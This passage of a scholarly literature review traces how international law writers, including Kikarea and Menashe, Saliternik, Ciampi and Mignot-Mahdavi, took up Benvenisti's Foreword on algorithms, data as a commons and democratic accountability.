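In 2019 the *Cambridge International Law Journal* published a special issue of papers from a March conference on new technologies, democracy and international law. The journal's editors-in-chief, Kikarea and Menashe (2019), introduced the issue with *The global governance of cyberspace*. They cite the Foreword in a dozen of their 59 footnotes, adopting its diagnosis and extending its remedy.

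To diagnose the problem, they rely on page 65 of the Foreword for the claims that algorithms weigh factors too rigidly to suit every case, leave no room for discretion, and treat people as objects. They also cite Benvenisti for the view that national law cannot deal with these problems alone. They draw on both Afterwords as well, citing McGregor for the argument that institutions should examine a technology before adopting it. They cite Casini for the suggestions that neutral bodies could check news stories for falsehoods around elections and that states should teach citizens about the limits of new technologies.

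The remedy starts from the fact that millions of people in many countries supply the data every day, usually without being able to foresee how anyone will use it. Combined, the data becomes a valuable source of knowledge. In Kikarea and Menashe's account, Benvenisti concludes that the holder's duties to users and states are what matter, whoever owns the data. He compares data with shared rivers. An upstream state can own a dam and still owe its neighbours information about the flow. Similarly, a company could own its records and still have to give governments, monitoring agencies and other governance bodies access to them in aggregate, anonymous form. He also invokes the "common heritage of mankind", a concept best known from the law of the deep seabed, whose minerals no state may claim for itself.

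Such access would help in the earlier election example, where only X knew how its feed had changed. An election commission with anonymous totals could compare how often false fraud stories appeared before and after the change, even in a country too small to threaten X with a fine. The access would be less useful to a person disputing a decision. The aid claimant with the borrowed phone needs someone to listen to their explanation, and statistics on a million claimants don't provide that. The commons therefore addresses Benvenisti's worry about manipulated information better than his worry about machines that nobody can argue with.

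It also depends on anonymity, which is hard to guarantee. Suppose a refugee agency shares a table of 4,000 registered people by age, sex and language, and only one woman over seventy speaks a particular language. Anyone who knows the camp can work out who she is. Kikarea and Menashe draw on Petra Molnar's article in the issue to present migrants' data as an example of why shared access matters. But they also report Molnar's fear that agencies will pass biometric data to other countries and to companies. A migrant's right to see her own file would reduce the agency's advantage over her, while a government's right to consult everyone's records could increase the risk Molnar describes, unless the records stayed anonymous. A workable rule would have to distinguish between these two kinds of access, which the language of common heritage doesn't do.

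Kikarea and Menashe accept that a truly global treaty is unrealistic for now. They suggest following environmental law, in which states often agree on general principles first and add specific duties later. To protect the ozone layer, for example, states adopted a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later.

The editors arrange the other articles around the commons idea, although many of the proposals they describe are more traditional. Mark Leiser wants users to be able to find out who has targeted them with political advertising. Louise Arimatsu calls for women to take an equal part in designing digital technologies. Shannon Raj Singh would sometimes prosecute social media companies for complicity in atrocities, but would first give local communities an independent mechanism for warning the companies. Apart from the prosecutions, these are forms of disclosure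 and participation, much like the communicative tools that Benvenisti had called ill-equipped, so scholars who shared his alarm apparently still saw a use for such tools.

Paolo Cavaliere argues in his article that platforms' uniform speech rules leave less room for local history and culture. The editors treat this as a reason to give local communities a voice in a global regime, but a single international standard could have the same effect.

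The special issue is weaker evidence of the Foreword's reach than it appears from its footnotes. Benvenisti was the journal's honorary editor-in-chief. He made the opening remarks at the conference and gave a talk, "'An AI for an AI': Toward Algorithmic Checks and Balances", which shares its subtitle with his Rejoinder. Frost, who later proposed the due diligence duty, was one of the two convenors. These ties don't count against the arguments, but they mean that the fullest treatment of data as a commons appeared in a journal issue with close ties to Benvenisti.

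### Participation without a chance to speak

*Big Data and the Right to Political Participation*, a February 2019 article by the Israeli legal scholar Michal Saliternik, comes closest to developing Benvenisti's worry about decisions based on raw data. Footnote 14 quotes his observation that cheap data leads governing bodies to regard two-way communication as "unnecessarily burdensome, if not superfluous". Saliternik uses the quotation to support a sentence about people who think that big data improves on hearings and notice-and-comment procedures because it draws in more of the population at low cost. The citation fits slightly awkwardly because Benvenisti was describing an attitude that troubled him. Saliternik is also troubled by it, and spends most of her article explaining why.

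Saliternik distinguishes data that people produce to influence policy from data that they produce for other purposes and authorities later reuse. Most of what authorities analyse is reused data, such as hospital records or the messages that drivers exchange through navigation apps. A driver who reports a traffic jam every morning may help a transport department decide where to widen a road, but she has not said that she wants a wider road and might prefer a bus. Saliternik calls this "mild participation" because it is passive and allows no discussion. An app for reporting potholes is a little better, since its users know that the city will read their reports, but they still can't debate how the city should spend its repair budget.

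Her other objection concerns people who produce little data. Studies she cites find that people with lower incomes and less education leave fewer digital traces. If two districts have 100 potholes each, but residents of the richer one report 60 through the app and residents of the poorer one report 15, a city that assigns its crews according to the reports will send four out of five to the richer district. Officials may not notice the imbalance because the figures look neutral, and Saliternik warns of an "illusion of inclusion". In Benvenisti's account, the public suffers mainly from too much communication of a bad kind. Saliternik's objection adds that some people may hardly register in the data at all.

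Saliternik looks for a remedy in the US Constitution. She argues for an "uncommon yet plausible" reading of the First Amendment that requires government to give citizens a real opportunity to discuss policy, and for a reading of the Fourteenth that requires all groups to be able to participate equally. She admits that under the prevailing interpretation of the equal protection clause, excluding poorer people from data analysis would probably survive a legal challenge. She also suggests using artificial intelligence to analyse complex texts in bulk, so that authorities could consider reasoned opinions as well as clicks. Language models can now do that cheaply, but summarising people's comments does not give them a reply.

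Saliternik's choice of national constitutional law shows that a scholar can share much of Benvenisti's diagnosis without looking to the law of global governance for a remedy. She probably did not take that diagnosis from the Foreword, because she had already outlined the project in an October 2017 abstract, *Big Data and the Right to Have Rights* (Saliternik 2017), with global administrative law among its keywords. She thanks Benvenisti for his comments on the later article, so either may have influenced the other.

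Others reached similar conclusions separately. Aust's *Undermining Human Agency and Democratic Infrastructures?*, a short 2018 essay on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, discusses the same two problems together but does not cite the Foreword in any of its 26 notes. Aust argues that a state must be able to give reasons for using its power, and that relying on algorithms makes this difficult. He thinks publishing the code would provide only a very thin explanation, because the algorithms' operations may not translate into the language in which states justify themselves to citizens. He also argues that customized information may dissolve the shared public that democracies need.

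The Foreword was therefore one statement of a concern that many international lawyers had by 2018, so its influence is hard to measure by citations. McGregor, Murray and Ng cite it for the gap between group results and individuals, but a scholar could easily find the same point elsewhere. *International Law and Democracy Revisited* (Klabbers, Lustig and colleagues, 2021), the introduction to EJIL's symposium on international law and democracy, reports that democracy in the digital age was among the most fashionable topics in more than 200 proposals. The introduction, which Saliternik co-wrote, does not cite the Foreword, but it has only seven footnotes, so the omission means little.

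### Citations as background

Some authors cite the Foreword only as an example of existing work. In *The Role of the Internet in International Law-Making, Implementation and Global Governance*, Ciampi (2021) puts it last in a footnote (her second) listing works on the role of international law in governing the internet. She says her article does not dwell on that question, and instead asks how the internet has changed the way international law is made.

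Ciampi's main interest is custom, the unwritten law that forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. She argues that online behaviour can itself count as practice. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, China and Russia sent medical teams abroad, and accounts of this spread over the internet. In her view, those accounts were evidence of a general duty to cooperate against the pandemic and also helped create that duty.

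Benvenisti's concerns are more relevant to this argument than their place in a footnote suggests. Ciampi acknowledges that the accounts served as propaganda for the states that sent the teams. If states can help make law by being seen to act, whoever decides what people see gains some influence over the law. Elsewhere in the article, she warns that digital evidence of crimes can be biased or manipulated. Lawyers looking online for evidence of customary law would need the same caution.

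Mignot-Mahdavi (2024), in *Anti-Solutionism and Anti-Formalism in Global Algorithmic Governance Studies*, also cites the Foreword in a second footnote, alongside two works on human rights and platforms, as an example of scholarship that uses the vocabulary of international law to think about platforms and other private actors. The citation is neutral, but the essay, an EJIL review of Claudia Aradau and Tobias Blanke's book *Algorithmic Reason*, later criticizes a way of writing about law and technology that the Foreword partly shares.

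### The critical approach to law and technology

Mignot-Mahdavi calls that way of writing "solutionist". A solutionist treats a technology as an object that causes problems and looks to law to fix them. Critical scholars doubt that law is separate from the problems. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Critical International Law and Technology*, Johns and Noll explain that scholars in the tradition behind their approach see the unjust effects of international law as part of its structure, and so do not expect better drafting to remove them. Johns and Noll distinguish their approach from solutionist work and from "constitutionalizing" work, which would extend constitutional principles to digital life.

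The Foreword has something of both, since Benvenisti wants new legal tools and wants law to protect dignity and the democratic state, but the critics do not say so. Mignot-Mahdavi takes her examples of solutionism largely from writing on weapons and cyber operations, and does not include Benvenisti among them. Applying her objections to him is therefore an inference, and some fit better than others.

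One objection is that procedures and individual rights can entrench a harmful system. Suppose a border agency uses a program that flags 60 in every 1,000 travellers from one country and 10 in every 1,000 from another. After protests, the agency gives everyone a right of appeal. An officer reviews each file and finds a plausible ground for suspicion, such as a one-way ticket paid for in cash. No single file reveals the sixfold difference, so the appeals leave it in place, and the agency can now cite them to defend the program. Mignot-Mahdavi draws on *Algorithmic Reason* for the point that such discrimination becomes visible only when somebody compares groups. Green's worry that human oversight can make faulty tools look legitimate gives the objection some support from outside the critical tradition.

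This is a strong objection to relying on appeals alone, but a weaker one to Benvenisti's position. He also doubts that the existing procedures are enough, and his data commons could provide the comparison, since a monitoring agency with access to the totals would immediately see the difference between 60 and 10.

Another of Mignot-Mahdavi's arguments poses a bigger problem for the commons. She says that privacy law treats whatever a system can record about people as what matters most about them. The law protects this data in principle but allows its collection when security or business requires it. Even those who want less collection therefore confirm the data's value. A commons would go further by giving public bodies their own interest in a steady supply of data. An agency that relied on platform data to monitor elections might hesitate to support a law that stopped platforms from gathering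 it.

Mignot-Mahdavi asks whether protecting people might instead require understanding them "in their unreadability". That phrase is difficult to turn into a rule for a border agency, although it may point towards collecting less data. She would probably resist the demand for a rule, because she wants lawyers to suspend the search for solutions long enough to see what law is already doing. She criticises Aradau and Blanke for returning to solutions at the end of their book. Her position is consistent, but an imperfect appeal is still better than none for a traveller whom the program has flagged and who needs to cross the border.

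The critical literature also complicates Benvenisti's objection to stereotyping, which assumes that the factors used to classify people are set in advance. In the symposium that Johns and Noll introduced, Geoff Gordon, Mignot-Mahdavi and Dimitri Van Den Meerssche argue that data-driven systems produce people as temporary clusters of attributes, without stable categories. If they are right, a duty to publish the categories might reveal little, because the system could have regrouped people by the time anyone read them.

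Suspicion of procedure is much older than the Foreword. Johns and Noll reprint a list of slogans compiled about two decades earlier by David Kennedy, a leading critical scholar of international law. One is "Down with proceduralization, with process, with participation". They find it hard to justify striking anything from the list. Taken literally, the slogan would rule out most of global administrative law. But Johns and Noll also draw on Martti Koskenniemi, another leading critical scholar, who defends formal law as "a culture of resistance to power" and a practice of accountability and openness. On that view, a refugee agency's duty to give reasons is worth having even though the agency may abuse it. This is fairly close to Benvenisti's culture of accountability.

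Mignot-Mahdavi's second theme, anti-formalism, brings her closer still to Benvenisti. She argues that lawyers should recognize ethical guidelines and other non-binding standards as law when those standards shape what institutions do, because people can then contest them properly. In support, she cites Kingsbury, among others, on the concept of law in global administrative law. She and Benvenisti disagree mainly about what to do next. Benvenisti would impose legal duties on those who govern in this way, while Mignot-Mahdavi first wants to expose the effects of the rules they already use.

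Klabbers and colleagues noticed a different weakness in the 2021 proposals. Quite a few included concerns about foreign interference in elections, but none addressed why voters were so receptive to it. Klabbers and colleagues connect this omission with an image of the individual as passive and in need of protection. Benvenisti's "voters-turned-users" resemble that individual. Casini's proposal to educate citizens gives them a more active role, though it may place too much of the burden on them.

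The critical approach has since gained ground in the journal that published the Foreword. In November 2024 the European Journal of International Law (2024) ran a book review symposium that included "International Law and Technology as a Critical Project". Other scholars seek a position between the critics and the reformers. Barrie Sander argued in EJIL's 2021 symposium that human rights law can make platforms more accountable if it allows states to intervene in markets against concentrated private power. He thinks it will fail if it mainly restricts state intervention. Sander also co-edited a January 2026 special issue on whether human rights offer a suitable vocabulary for governing platforms (Belic, Canfield and colleagues, 2026, *The Promise and Perils of Human Rights for Governing Digital Platforms*).
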